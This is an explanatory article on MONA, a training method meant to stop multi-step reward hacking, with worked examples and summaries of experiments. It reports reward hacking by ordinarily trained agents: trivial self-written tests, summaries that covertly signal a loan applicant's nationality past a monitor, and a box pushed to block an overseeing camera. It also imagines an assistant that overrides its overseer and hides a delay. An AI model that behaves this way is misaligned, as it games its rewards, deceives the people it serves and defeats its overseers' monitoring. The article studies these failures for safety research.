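# Whether AI agents trained one step at a time take on their overseer's long-term goals

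## How can training that looks one step ahead produce an agent that acts for the long term?

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts and receives a score, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. In most versions, an action also gets credit for its later results, so a chess move can be reinforced by a win forty moves later. Since 2014, some AI safety researchers have argued for removing this delayed credit. In their proposals, an overseer (a person, a team, another model, or a mix of these) judges each step by how useful it looks for the future. Training then strengthens or weakens the step based only on that judgment, not on what happens afterwards.

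*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, presents the best-developed proposal. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The optimization is myopic, or short-sighted, because each step is trained only on its own reward. The approval is far-sighted because the overseer considers the long run when scoring each step, so the scores reflect the overseer's long-term aims. The training procedure is much clearer than what a system learns about those aims or whether it ends up with aims of its own.

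### A report in two steps

Suppose an assistant is writing a market report for a client. In the first step, it writes a draft and either checks the figures against their sources or skips the check. In the second step, it sends the report. The *policy* is the trained system seen as a rule that picks an action in each situation, which here means what the assistant does when a client requests a report. A *reward* is a number given for a single step. Say the reward is −1 for checking, because it takes time, and 0 for skipping the check. Sending the report earns 10 if the figures are correct and the client is happy, and 4 if they are not.

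The *return* is the sum of the rewards from start to finish. Designers usually *discount* later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, checking and then shipping brings −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and skipping brings 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. These totals are *action values*, written Q. An action value is the discounted reward to expect after taking an action and then continuing in a stated way. If the assistant were going to leave the draft unsent, checking would be worth −1 and skipping 0, so skipping would rank higher. The *advantage* of an action is its value minus the value of the situation under the current policy. For a half-trained assistant that checks half the time, the situation is worth 5.8, the average of 8 and 3.6, so checking has an advantage of 2.2 and skipping one of −2.2.

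Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward the action with the highest total:

$$\pi(s_t) = \operatorname{argmax}_a \left[\, r(s_t, a) + \mathbb{E}\left( \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T \right) \right]$$

Here π is the policy, s_t the situation at step t, a an action and r(s_t, a) the reward for taking it there. The later r's are the rewards at the steps that follow, up to the last step, T, if the policy carries on from there. "Argmax" means the action that makes the expression in square brackets largest, and 𝔼 is an average over the ways events might go. Only the sum on the right accounts for later steps, so it is through this sum that the client's reaction to the shipped report strengthens the earlier decision to check.

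Without that sum, the training is myopic and nothing more. It compares −1 with 0, and the assistant learns to skip the check. MONA puts something else in the empty place:

$$\pi(s) = \operatorname{argmax}_a \left[\, r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a) \right]$$

The first term, r_I, is the immediate reward for the step. The second, r_A, is the approval reward, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as "an overseer's estimation of the improvement to future prospects" that the action brings. An overseer who knows that clients dislike wrong figures might give 9 for checking the figures and 4 for skipping the check.

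| Training | Checks the figures | Skips the check | Favored action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | −1 + 9 = 8 | 0 + 3.6 = 3.6 | Checking |
| Myopic, immediate reward only | −1 | 0 | Skipping |
| MONA | −1 + 9 = 8 | 0 + 4 = 4 | Checking |

The assistant now learns to check, even though the drafting step receives no reward from the client. The overseer's numbers need not be exact. Approval of 6 for checking and 4 for skipping it would still favor checking, by 5 to 4. If the overseer saw no point in checking and gave both options 3, the assistant would learn to skip it. In *MONA*, a blog post that shares the paper's short title, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call the ordinary mechanism "foresight-via-optimization" and their own "foresight-via-reward".

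In principle, the second mechanism can do everything the first can. Farquhar and colleagues prove that one-step training yields an optimal policy if the approval equals the reward an optimal policy could expect from the next step on. If the approval instead equals the reward some expert would go on to receive, the trained policy does at least as well as the expert in every situation. Both results assume perfect optimization and approval values that no real overseer has, but they show that training one step at a time does not rule out long-term competence.

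Swapping one source of foresight for the other is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an unwanted strategy earns high reward only because several steps work together. Suppose the assistant words its draft so that the client overlooks an awkward caveat, and the shipped report then earns a reward of 12. Ordinary training reinforces that wording whether or not anybody understands why it earns reward. Under MONA, the client's later satisfaction doesn't reinforce the wording, which would have to win the overseer's approval at the drafting stage. In the MONA team's experiments, the method prevented hacks of this general kind that ordinary training produced.

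MONA removes good strategies that the overseer cannot understand, along with the bad ones. The standard example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult, if not impossible, to produce such a move with MONA.

### From approval-directed agents to MONA

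Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a forerunner of these schemes in 2014, which he called "approval-directed agents". Such an agent estimates how highly its human overseer would rate each available action after long consideration, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano conceded that the agent does only what looks good to both itself and the overseer, so the weaker judge of the two limits how well it can perform. In exchange, he expected mistakes to be mild. A careless overseer gets a half-hearted agent, whereas a slightly wrong goal can produce an agent that works against its users and has reason to hide this.

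In April 2022, Ought, a research organization building an AI research assistant called Elicit, published *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. It places machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers optimize the whole system for final results. At the other, they break a task into parts that people can understand, and they supervise the reasoning in each part. One example is an AI that advises on business decisions. Developers could train it on eventual returns, so that it favors decisions that look good in hindsight, or train it to imitate decisions that look good to a supervisor in advance. Ought gave most of the credit for any new ideas to Christiano and another researcher, Jonathan Uesato.

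A few months later Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed a simpler version that also owed much to Christiano. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) calls it process-based optimization. The system's task is to produce a plan that looks good to humans, and its reward depends on whether the plan makes sense to them, not on how well it works. The scheme does not require humans to be able to see the system's thinking.

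The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes noticed this difference from Ought's version only after a 7,000-word comment thread with Karnofsky. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (Byrnes, 2023) reconstructs the procedure as follows. The system thinks in isolation from the outside world and then proposes a step. Now and then an auditor freezes the process and scores the proposal before anyone carries it out. The score updates only what the system did since the previous step. The procedure would still allow five hours of brainstorming that no human can read, provided the system had no contact with the world during that time.

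Byrnes later added "MONA" to his title, and Shah, replying to him under the MONA blog post, confirmed that it was the same idea, which had reached the team from Christiano, partly through Uesato. The DeepMind work stated the idea formally, tested it, and distinguished it from "process supervision", which had by then become the usual term for grading individual steps, such as those in a solution to a math problem. Developers can grade steps and still let later rewards flow back to earlier ones. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a policy trained this way learns a process that looks good and also exploits the final score. MONA stops later rewards from flowing back to earlier steps and requires approval that does not depend on observing what the action led to.

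### A close relative already in use

Most people who have used a chatbot have used a system trained partly in this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate single replies, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. If one reply counts as one step, and ratings of later turns don't affect the reward for earlier ones, this is myopic optimization of human approval. MONA makes the same comparison, and considers RLHF on single replies preferable for safety to training end to end on the results of long tasks. The raters may also supply foresight. MONA cites earlier research which found that human feedback often contains it.

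MONA differs in also allowing a reward from the environment alongside the approval, such as a reward for code that passes its tests. Developers can also lengthen the horizon by a few steps, which moves the method gradually toward ordinary reinforcement learning. Neither method stops a model from exploiting its raters within a single reply, as a chatbot does when it tells users what they want to hear.

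Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend their own method, MONA, for the systems of early 2025. Developers could still catch and patch most reward hacking, the possible damage was limited, and an agent trained with MONA will almost by definition earn less of the measured reward than an ordinary one. They advised improving monitoring first. But they said MONA might become necessary, though not sufficient, once models appear capable of replicating themselves, and might be worth using earlier if a developer cannot tolerate even rare disguised failures.

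### Short-sighted training and short-sighted thinking

"Myopic" can describe a training algorithm or a way of making decisions, and the two are easily confused. Training is myopic if no credit flows back from later steps, while decision-making is myopic if the policy doesn't weigh later consequences. Christiano's 2014 agent was a proposal about how to make decisions. The MONA equation concerns training, and its "argmax" describes the behavior that training pushes toward, not necessarily a calculation inside the system. Karnofsky also distinguished the two ideas, listing systems that "just want to get a good result immediately" separately from process-based optimization.

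To score well at the drafting step, the assistant working on the report must choose what the overseer will rate highly, and the overseer judges by the likely effect on the client. A simple habit of checking every figure in a draft might be enough. But the policy might also learn to predict the client's reaction, since that helps it anticipate the overseer's score.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made this point in a 2020 critique of myopic training that the MONA paper cites. He compared an agent trained in the ordinary way on some reward with one trained myopically, where the approval for each action is the highest total reward the agent could expect after taking it. Both agents do well by estimating the same quantities, so if planning helps one, it helps the other. Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, disputed much of the critique but accepted this part. He wrote that myopic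 training need not produce myopic thinking, and is not particularly likely to in generally intelligent systems.

Shah argued for the method on the grounds that a small error in an ordinary reward can cause training to reward catastrophic behavior, while a small error in approval is unlikely to. Ngo doubted even that, because an overseer good enough to train a competitive agent would have to do much the same long-range evaluation. The point they agree on shows only that myopic training can reward far-sighted computation, not how often training produces it when a habit would earn the same score.

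An agent can also acquire foresight before this training begins. Language models learn to predict one fragment of text at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs because the people whose writing they learned from were planning ahead. So when Farquhar and colleagues write that a MONA agent does not "care" (their quotation marks) about the returns from its future actions, they are right about the training objective, which includes no later rewards, but this does not settle what a trained policy prefers. According to the blog post, an agent's goals may differ from its reward because of goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that fits the rewards it received in training but departs from the intended goal in new situations.

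After training, the assistant checks its figures every time. One explanation is *inherited foresight*, meaning that it acts with the future in view only because, and only as far as, it expects the overseer to approve. Another is a *long-horizon goal*, a preference about later states of the world, such as accurate reports in circulation or a satisfied client, that affects its choices even when approval does not depend on them. That goal might match the overseer's or only have coincided with it so far. If the overseer approved whenever the assistant checked its figures in training, its record fits either explanation.

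The two kinds of assistant would behave differently if the overseer wanted the report sent unchecked, perhaps because the client needed rough numbers within the hour. An assistant with inherited foresight would send it. One with a long-horizon goal might run the check anyway, and might avoid mentioning the delay. The question is which kind approval-based training tends to produce, and whether anyone could tell beforehand.

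## How much of the overseer's goal does an approval signal contain?

Before asking what a policy learns from approval scores, it helps to know what anyone could learn from them. Imagine an outsider who receives every score the overseer would give, along with a description of what each action leads to, and who tries to work out what the overseer wants. Ngo's 2020 critique of myopic training contains a formula for doing this. He used it to argue that every myopic training setup has an ordinary counterpart with the same best policy:

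$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

M(s, a) is the total score for taking action a in situation s, which in MONA is the immediate reward plus approval. The action leads to situation s′, and the "max" term is the highest score available there. That score measures how much is still to come, so subtracting it, discounted by γ, from M(s, a) leaves what the step itself is worth.

A simplified version of the market report task has two situations, A and B. In A, there is no draft yet, and the assistant can either draft, which leads to B, or idle, which leaves it in A. In B, it can either ship the report, which ends the task, or idle, which leaves it in B. The overseer values only a shipped report, which is worth 10, and discounts future value by a factor of γ = 0.9 per step. In B, shipping scores 10 and idling scores 9, because the report can still ship one step later. In A, drafting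 scores 9 and idling scores 8.1.

| Step | Leads to | Score (action value) | Reward the formula returns | Score (advantage) | Reward the formula returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft in A | B | 9 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Idle in A | A | 8.1 | 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Ship in B | End | 10 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Idle in B | B | 9 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 | −1 | −1 |

When the scores are action values, the formula returns 10 for shipping and 0 for everything else, which matches the overseer's aim. Drafting scored 9 only because shipping comes after it.

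The formula works for any table of scores. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how rewards determine the behavior of language models, proves that putting the returned reward back into the definition of an action value reproduces the original scores. If γ is below 1, no other scores fit that reward. Recomputing two tables from their own next-step values shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its size, so two tables that both stay unchanged must be identical. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) proves a similar one-to-one match for text generation without discounting. A text only gets longer, so no situation repeats, and one can work out the rewards backwards from the last fragment.

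### What the outsider must already know

The outsider needs the right discount factor to recover the overseer's rewards. Assuming γ = 0.5 would give rewards of 4 for drafting, 3.6 for idling in A, 10 for shipping and 4 for idling in B. Assuming γ = 0 would give rewards equal to the scores, as if the overseer liked drafting for its own sake. Each set of rewards, combined with its discount factor, fits the scores perfectly and leads to the same choice of actions, so the outsider cannot tell even from exact scores how far ahead the overseer was looking.

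Approval scores can also leave out part of the overseer's goal when an action's result depends on chance. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that exact action values determine the average reward for each action but not the reward for each possible result. Suppose shipping pleases the client half the time. One overseer values a pleased client at 20 and a displeased one at 0, and another reverses those values. Both expect 10 from shipping, so they give it identical scores. With a new client who is pleased nine times in ten, the first overseer would expect 18 and the second 2.

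Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Where the effects of actions change, a reward that fitted the old scores perfectly could have almost any consequence in the new setting. This result assumes that the reward can depend on what an action leads to. If the reward is attached to the action itself, exact action values determine the reward.

### Scores that only compare actions

An overseer might instead score each step by its advantage, measured here against the best course of action. Drafting and shipping then score 0, while idling scores −0.9 in A and −1 in B. The best score in every situation is 0, so the formula subtracts 0 and returns the scores unchanged. These scores match an overseer who dislikes idling, slightly more once a draft exists, and doesn't care about shipped reports.

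The same behavior is nevertheless optimal under both rewards. Reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner, explains why. Careless shaping can teach the wrong behavior. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe how two researchers in the 1990s rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but forgot to penalize riding away from it. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

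Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs of this sort to the form of the added reward and gave a form that avoids them. The designer assigns each situation a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds only the change in potential:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A cyclist who gains potential by riding forward now loses it by riding back. Over a whole course of action, the agent loses the potential it gained on entering each situation when it leaves, so only the potential of the starting point remains. The scores of all plans from the same start therefore shift by the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change.

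The advantages in the example are the original reward after shaping of this kind, with each situation's value as its potential. Those values are 9 for A, 10 for B and 0 once the task is over. Starting in A, drafting and shipping without delay is worth 9 under the original reward, waiting one step first is worth 8.1, and idling forever is worth 0. Under the advantages, the same three plans are worth 0, −0.9 and −9, each 9 less than before.

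Shaping preserves the best behavior, but the shaped reward no longer shows which outcome the overseer wants. Skalse and colleagues show that this loss is general, because advantages determine a reward only up to potential-based shaping, in addition to the ambiguity from chance. The loss would matter if the office changed. Suppose a colleague now writes the draft whenever the assistant idles, while the assistant's own drafts vanish. An agent that wants to ship reports would idle once and then ship, but an agent that wants to avoid the penalties would keep drafting forever, since idling carries a penalty of 0.9 and drafting carries none.

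MONA's approval is closer to an advantage, because Farquhar and colleagues define it as an improvement in prospects and call it a kind of reward shaping. If "improvement" means the discounted value of the next situation minus the value of the present one, then the fall in prospects from 10 to 0 after shipping cancels the immediate reward of 10. An outsider who saw the immediate reward separately would still notice it, but Farquhar and colleagues note that developers may in practice give a single combined score.

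It makes little difference to a myopic learner whether it receives action values or advantages, because it only compares actions within one situation, and subtracting the same number from all of them doesn't change how they compare. Some training algorithms do this subtraction anyway. In their code-writing experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained a second language model alongside the policy to estimate value. Such an estimator is usually used to subtract the expected score.

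### Recovering the goal with one extra fact

Researchers who infer rewards from behavior run into the same ambiguity. *Beyond Imitation* (2025), a paper on language models that learn from expert demonstrations, describes the inferred reward as unique only up to potential-based shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) mentions a remedy, which is to fix the reward of one action, the "anchor action", in advance.

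In the example, it is enough for the outsider to know that idling earns no reward by itself. Idling in B then only delays everything by one step, which at γ = 0.9 loses a tenth of B's value. Idling in B scores −1, so B must be worth 10. Shipping scores 0, so no action in B is better, and because shipping ends the task, its reward must be the full 10. The same reasoning gives A a value of 9 and drafting a reward of 0.

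So a reader with the right assumption could infer the goal from the advantages. Someone who assumed that idling was unpleasant in itself could take the same scores to show only a dislike of idling. How much of a goal a signal contains depends partly on what its reader already believes about the overseer.

### What perfect approval guarantees

The two theorems about MONA mentioned earlier use the full value of the next situation as the approval, so immediate reward plus approval is an action value. In the first, the values come from an optimal policy. The proof runs as follows:

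1. The approval for an action is the discounted total that an optimal policy would collect from the next situation onward. Adding the immediate reward gives the action's value under the best possible continuation.
2. Perfect myopic training picks the action with the highest sum. That action is the first move of some best plan, so taking it gives nothing away.
3. The same is true in the next situation, wherever the policy lands, and in every one after that. A policy that gives nothing away at any step is optimal.

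The second theorem replaces the optimal policy with an expert who may be far from optimal. An action's score is now its immediate reward plus the reward the expert would collect afterwards. The highest-scoring action scores at least as high as the expert's own choice, which is among the options. Taking that action once and then handing over to the expert therefore does at least as well as letting the expert act throughout. For the same reason, taking two such actions before handing over does at least as well as taking one. Extending this until the expert never takes over gives a policy that does at least as well as the expert from every situation. Farquhar and colleagues think of this as one step of improvement, with plain imitation as zero steps.

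One step of improvement over the expert can achieve very little. Suppose the expert never ships anything. In B, shipping scores 10 and idling scores 0, so the trained policy learns to ship. In A, drafting and idling both score 0 because the expert would never ship the draft, so the policy may idle there forever. It improves on the expert only where the reward is one step away. If developers then used the improved policy as the new expert, drafting would score 9. Repeating this would propagate the reward back through longer and longer tasks, much as ordinary reinforcement learning does.

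The pessimistic scores also mislead the outsider. The overseer wanted reports shipped but expected nobody to ship them. Ngo's formula assumes that the best available action comes next, so from these scores it returns −9 for drafting, −9 for idling in B and 10 for shipping, as if the overseer disliked drafts. Replacing the formula's maximum with an average over what the expert would do gives the right answer, and Skalse and colleagues use that version in their proof. But the outsider then has to know whose future conduct the overseer had in mind. Real overseers often misjudge the future, and an outsider who sees only their scores can mistake a wrong forecast for a preference.

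### Human preferences that look like rewards

People who train AI systems usually compare two pieces of behavior and say which they prefer; they rarely state action values. Developers then fit a reward function to many of these choices. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that people choose by regret, meaning how far each piece falls short of the best the agent could have done. Developers usually assume instead that people prefer the piece that contains more reward.

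They illustrate this with two short paths through a grid where every step gives a reward of −1. Both paths take two steps and total −2, so the usual assumption predicts that people will have no preference between them. But one path is the best possible, while the other leaves the agent 4 points worse off than it needed to be, a shortfall called regret. Most people would presumably choose the first. In earlier work, Knox and other researchers found that regret also explained a set of real human preferences better than total reward did.

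If that is right, developers who think they have learned a reward have learned something close to the optimal advantage. This does no harm in myopic training, since choosing the action with the highest advantage in each situation is already optimal. It can cause problems in ordinary training, where the learner adds up discounted future rewards. When the pieces of behavior being compared are equally long, adding a constant to the learned function doesn't change the preferences it predicts, so the data can't determine that constant. If we add 2 to every advantage in the report example, a myopic learner in B still ships, because shipping scores 2 and idling scores 1. An ordinary learner idles in B forever, because collecting 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 10.

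Knox and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,080 simulated runs on small grid worlds, with preferences that a program generated from regret. They compared agents that used the learned function one step at a time with agents that treated it as a reward to accumulate. Performance differed in 75 runs. In 73 of those, they could predict which agent did better from whether looping could gain reward or only lose it. The difference disappeared when they shifted the function so that the best action in every situation scored exactly 0.

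Knox and colleagues apply the same idea to the reply-by-reply training of ChatGPT and other chatbots, which in effect sets γ to 0, so that later rewards don't count. This is an odd way to use a reward in a conversation of many turns, but it makes sense if the raters were already weighing where each reply would lead. Their argument is an interpretation of why the method works, and they don't think regret describes all human preferences. But it suggests that any foresight the raters supply helps identify good replies without specifying the goal those replies serve.

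### Every policy is optimal for some reward

In a discussion under Ngo's critique, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected that the conversion proves too much because it works for any scores, including random ones. Suppose a random number generator gives 0.3 to drafting and 0.8 to idling in A, then 0.6 to shipping and 0.1 to idling in B. The formula returns rewards of −0.24, 0.08, 0.6 and −0.44. A policy that follows the scores will idle in A forever, which is optimal for those rewards even though nobody had that aim. Every policy is optimal for some reward in this sense. For example, a robot that only twitches is optimal if twitching is what gets rewarded. Turner concluded that an argument about approval must rely on specific facts about how the overseer arrives at it.

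Ngo's case did include such a fact, which is that a competitive agent's overseer has to do long-range evaluation and a random number generator does not. That evaluation can leave a trace in the scores. Drafting in A and idling in B both lead to B. With the overseer's action values, the formula gives both steps a reward of 0, so a reward that depends only on the resulting situation fits all four scores. That reward is 10 for a finished report and 0 for anything else. With the random scores, the formula gives the two steps −0.24 and −0.44, so no reward that depends only on the resulting situation can fit. The advantages also fail this test, although a far-sighted overseer produced them, because shaping has changed the rewards for individual steps.

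A goal can therefore concisely explain a far-sighted overseer's scores, and an outsider with enough background knowledge could infer it. The policy does not need to infer the goal during training, because a habit of drafting when there is no draft and shipping when there is one earns the highest approval in every situation.

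## Does the training reward give the policy a reason to set up later steps?

Even where a simple habit would score well, the training might reward the policy for setting up later steps, for example by wording the draft of the market report so that the client will be easier to please. This depends on which later events can affect the reward for the drafting step. Researchers can work this out by drawing a causal diagram.

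### Tracing incentives through a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) develops a method based on *causal influence diagrams*. Such a diagram has a node for the agent's decision, one or more "utility" nodes for what the agent is supposed to maximize, and nodes for other relevant facts about the world. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second.

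One of their examples is a system that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by influencing the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. The indirect effect is a problem because posts that stir up strong emotions might make the user's clicks easier to predict, so the system could earn more by changing the user.

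Everitt and colleagues call this an *instrumental control incentive*. To test for one, pick a variable X, such as the user's opinions. Imagine that X takes the value it would have had under some other decision d, while everything else the real decision affects stays the same. The agent has a control incentive on X if this swap changes the utility it can expect, whichever optimal policy π* it follows:

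$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\,U_{X_d} \mid o\,\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\,U \mid o\,\right]$$

Here U is the total utility, o is what the agent observes when it decides, and U with the subscript X_d is the utility after the swap.

In the market report task, wording that hid an awkward caveat raised the client's final reward from 10 to 12. Suppose the assistant uses that wording, but the client forms the impression that plain wording would have given. The final reward drops back to 10. Because changing only the client's impression changes the final reward, ordinary training gives the assistant an incentive to control that impression.

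Often the numbers are unnecessary. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram permits a control incentive on X exactly when a path along the arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility node. No choice of numbers can create the incentive without such a path. When there is a path, some choice of numbers would create the incentive, but the real ones may not, and the diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive would be.

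For the recommender, they propose rewarding the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions would earn no reward. Farquhar and colleagues describe this redesign as a special case of MONA in which the environment supplies no reward.

### The routes that MONA cuts

Farquhar and colleagues apply the same criterion to their own method, MONA, in Theorem 3.1. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action has a control incentive on every later situation and reward. Under MONA, the incentive covers only the situation the action directly produces, the immediate reward and the approval for that step.

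The proof consists of tracing arrows. In ordinary training, every later reward counts toward the objective, and a chain of situations connects the action to each of them:

$$a_t \to s_t \to s_{t+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$$

In this diagram, s_t is the situation that action a_t produces, not the one in which the agent chose it. The chain passes through every situation up to step j and ends in a reward that counts, so the criterion permits a control incentive on each node in the chain.

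Under MONA, the routes from the action to a utility node are much shorter. Both pass through s_t, one to the immediate reward and the other to the approval. The action still affects s_{t+1} and everything after it, because the world works the same way under either method. But the arrows from s_{t+1} lead only to later rewards, which are not part of the objective for this action.

The result is stronger for MONA than for ordinary training. Under MONA, the policy has no incentive to set up later steps, whatever the numbers are, because there is no route from those steps to the reward for the current one. Ordinary training has such a route, which makes the incentive possible but doesn't guarantee it. Whether hiding a caveat raises the reward there depends on the client.

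In the report example, suppose the overseer gives a checked draft an approval of 9 whether or not the wording hides the caveat. Both drafts then score 8 under MONA. Under ordinary training, the plain draft is worth 8 and the misleading one −1 + 0.9 × 12 = 9.8. In this case, MONA removes the extra reward for the misleading draft but doesn't penalize it.

The proof holds only if the diagram is correct. If the overseer waited to see the client's reaction before scoring the draft, the diagram would need an arrow from that reaction to the approval, and the draft could again affect the approval through the client's reaction. The criterion also does not cover side effects. A MONA agent may change later situations a great deal, for better or worse, as a by-product of actions that earn approval now.

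A commenter under the MONA blog post compared the setup to an economic model in which each generation maximizes only its own welfare. A generation can predict what its successors will do without valuing their welfare, and it may still want to restrict their choices. The MONA team agreed that the two seemed related. They hoped there would be little conflict between the "generations" of a MONA agent, because the overseer is meant to make long-term plans possible, but they thought conflict could arise if the overseer was bad enough.

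### Tests that are easy to pass

Farquhar and colleagues tested the prediction in three environments they built to make multi-step reward hacking likely and easy to see. In each environment's main experiment, ordinary training and MONA received identical feedback and differed only in whether later rewards also trained earlier steps.

In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, reads a programming problem and writes ten tests for it. In a second step, it writes a program and earns a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passes, minus a small penalty for length. A frozen copy of the same model grades whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the problem well. The agent can therefore make the second step's reward easier to earn by writing correct but trivial tests.

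Gemini was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement, the team told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. They used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times with different random seeds.

The agent given ordinary training earned more of the measured reward, but its programs did worse on high-quality tests it had never seen. After about 500 training steps, it was cheating blatantly. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Later in training, the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

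Both agents tried hacks of this kind during training, so a failure to find them does not explain MONA's success. The starting model's behavior also matters. In early versions of the task, the model had little tendency to hack, and ordinary training produced safe policies too.

### Hiding an applicant's nationality

In the second environment, the same model reviews the team's computer-generated loan applications. It summarizes an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan after reading only its own summary. A frozen copy of Gemini monitors the summary and subtracts up to 1 point for direct or indirect references to nationality. The reward for the decision is 1 if it matches the label in the data and −1 otherwise.

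The team set the labels so that every Welsh applicant should be accepted and every English one rejected, while the applicant's cash flow gives the right answer only 70% of the time. An agent that relies on cash flow alone can therefore expect at most 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4 per decision. A higher score shows that information about nationality is influencing the decisions.

Across five seeds per method, the MONA agent's final score was close to 0.4 and the ordinary agent's was nearly perfect, yet the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 for both. To test whether nationality was driving the decisions, the researchers changed the nationality in each application and kept everything else the same, including the label. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed.

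The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one example, a teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the summary called her debt-to-income ratio very low. When it described her as English, the summary stressed how little disposable income she had and called for careful consideration.

In one run, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The agent still hid it, so the monitor may not have caused the hiding. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training, and that this reluctance shaped which strategies it explored.

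They also checked whether the hack needed two coordinated steps. They gave the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini and compared its decisions with the agent's. Early in ordinary training, the untrained copy did almost as well as the agent, so slanting the summary was enough. Later, the agent did better than the copy as it learned to read its own cues, even though the copy did worse with the newer summaries.

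MONA avoided both forms of the hack because the reward for the decision never trained the summary. Its agent also earned about twice as much reward as the untrained copy, but this gap was harmless because the agent wrote neutral summaries and then learned to make good decisions from them.

### Blocking the camera

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent can push two boxes into a hole. Each box earns 1 point, and each move subtracts 0.01. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is supposed to deliver only one. The hack is to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

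Farquhar and colleagues simulated the overseer by computing the best policy for a corrected reward, which gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for each additional box. The approval for an action reflects how well that policy would do afterwards. Under MONA, the agent still earns an immediate point for a second box, but it earns none for the earlier push that blocks the camera, and the approval gives it no reason to make that push.

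In one version of the experiment, they trained a neural network with proximal policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final figures from the data that the team released:

| Training | Hacks the camera | Delivers one box as intended | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

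Heath took these numbers from the released files and did not repeat the full training, so they confirm the original results but are not an independent replication. They also come from MONA runs in which the overseer knows the intended solution perfectly. Heath's own short pilot runs used learned models as the overseer instead, which introduces other difficulties.

MONA might have prevented the hack only by making the agent less likely to discover it. To test whether MONA also removes the incentive to hack, the team started MONA training from a policy that always hacked. The agent stopped hacking and learned the intended behavior in roughly as many steps as an agent starting from scratch. The team plotted the best of three runs, and the other two looked similar. MONA can therefore remove a strategy the agent already uses, at least when another action scores better. The experiment doesn't show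 whether MONA would remove a long-term goal that leads to equally well-approved actions.

The team also tried Auction, an environment with several agents, but the results were inconclusive and they left it out of the main comparison.

### Lengthening the horizon

To lengthen MONA's horizon, developers can use M-step training, in which an action gets credit for the rewards over M steps and the overseer's approval stands in for everything after that. If we count M so that M = 1 gives MONA, the training pushes the policy toward

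$$\pi(s_t) = \operatorname{argmax}_a \, \mathbb{E}\left[\, \sum_{k=0}^{M-1} \gamma^k\, r_I(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k}) + r_A(s_{t+M-1}, a_{t+M-1}) \right]$$

where a is the action at step t and the policy chooses the later ones. The market report has only two steps, so M = 2 is already enough to reward the misleading draft.

In Camera Dropbox, hacking became more common as the horizon grew. When the researchers added random noise to the approval to imitate an overseer with bad foresight, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without hacking at some middle horizon. With no approval at all, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than it did with very noisy approval.

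The longest safe horizon depends on how many steps the hack takes. In a variant with four partly transparent boxes, the agent had to line up one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. Developers of a real system wouldn't know the length of the shortest hack, so they would have to guess conservatively.

Rewards beyond the M-step cutoff can still influence an action indirectly. With M = 2, the first action gets credit for the reward at the second step. But the policy's choice at the second step was trained on rewards from the second and third steps, so the third step's reward can affect the first action. Farquhar and colleagues call this hard to predict but expect it to be milder than the effect of optimizing those rewards directly.

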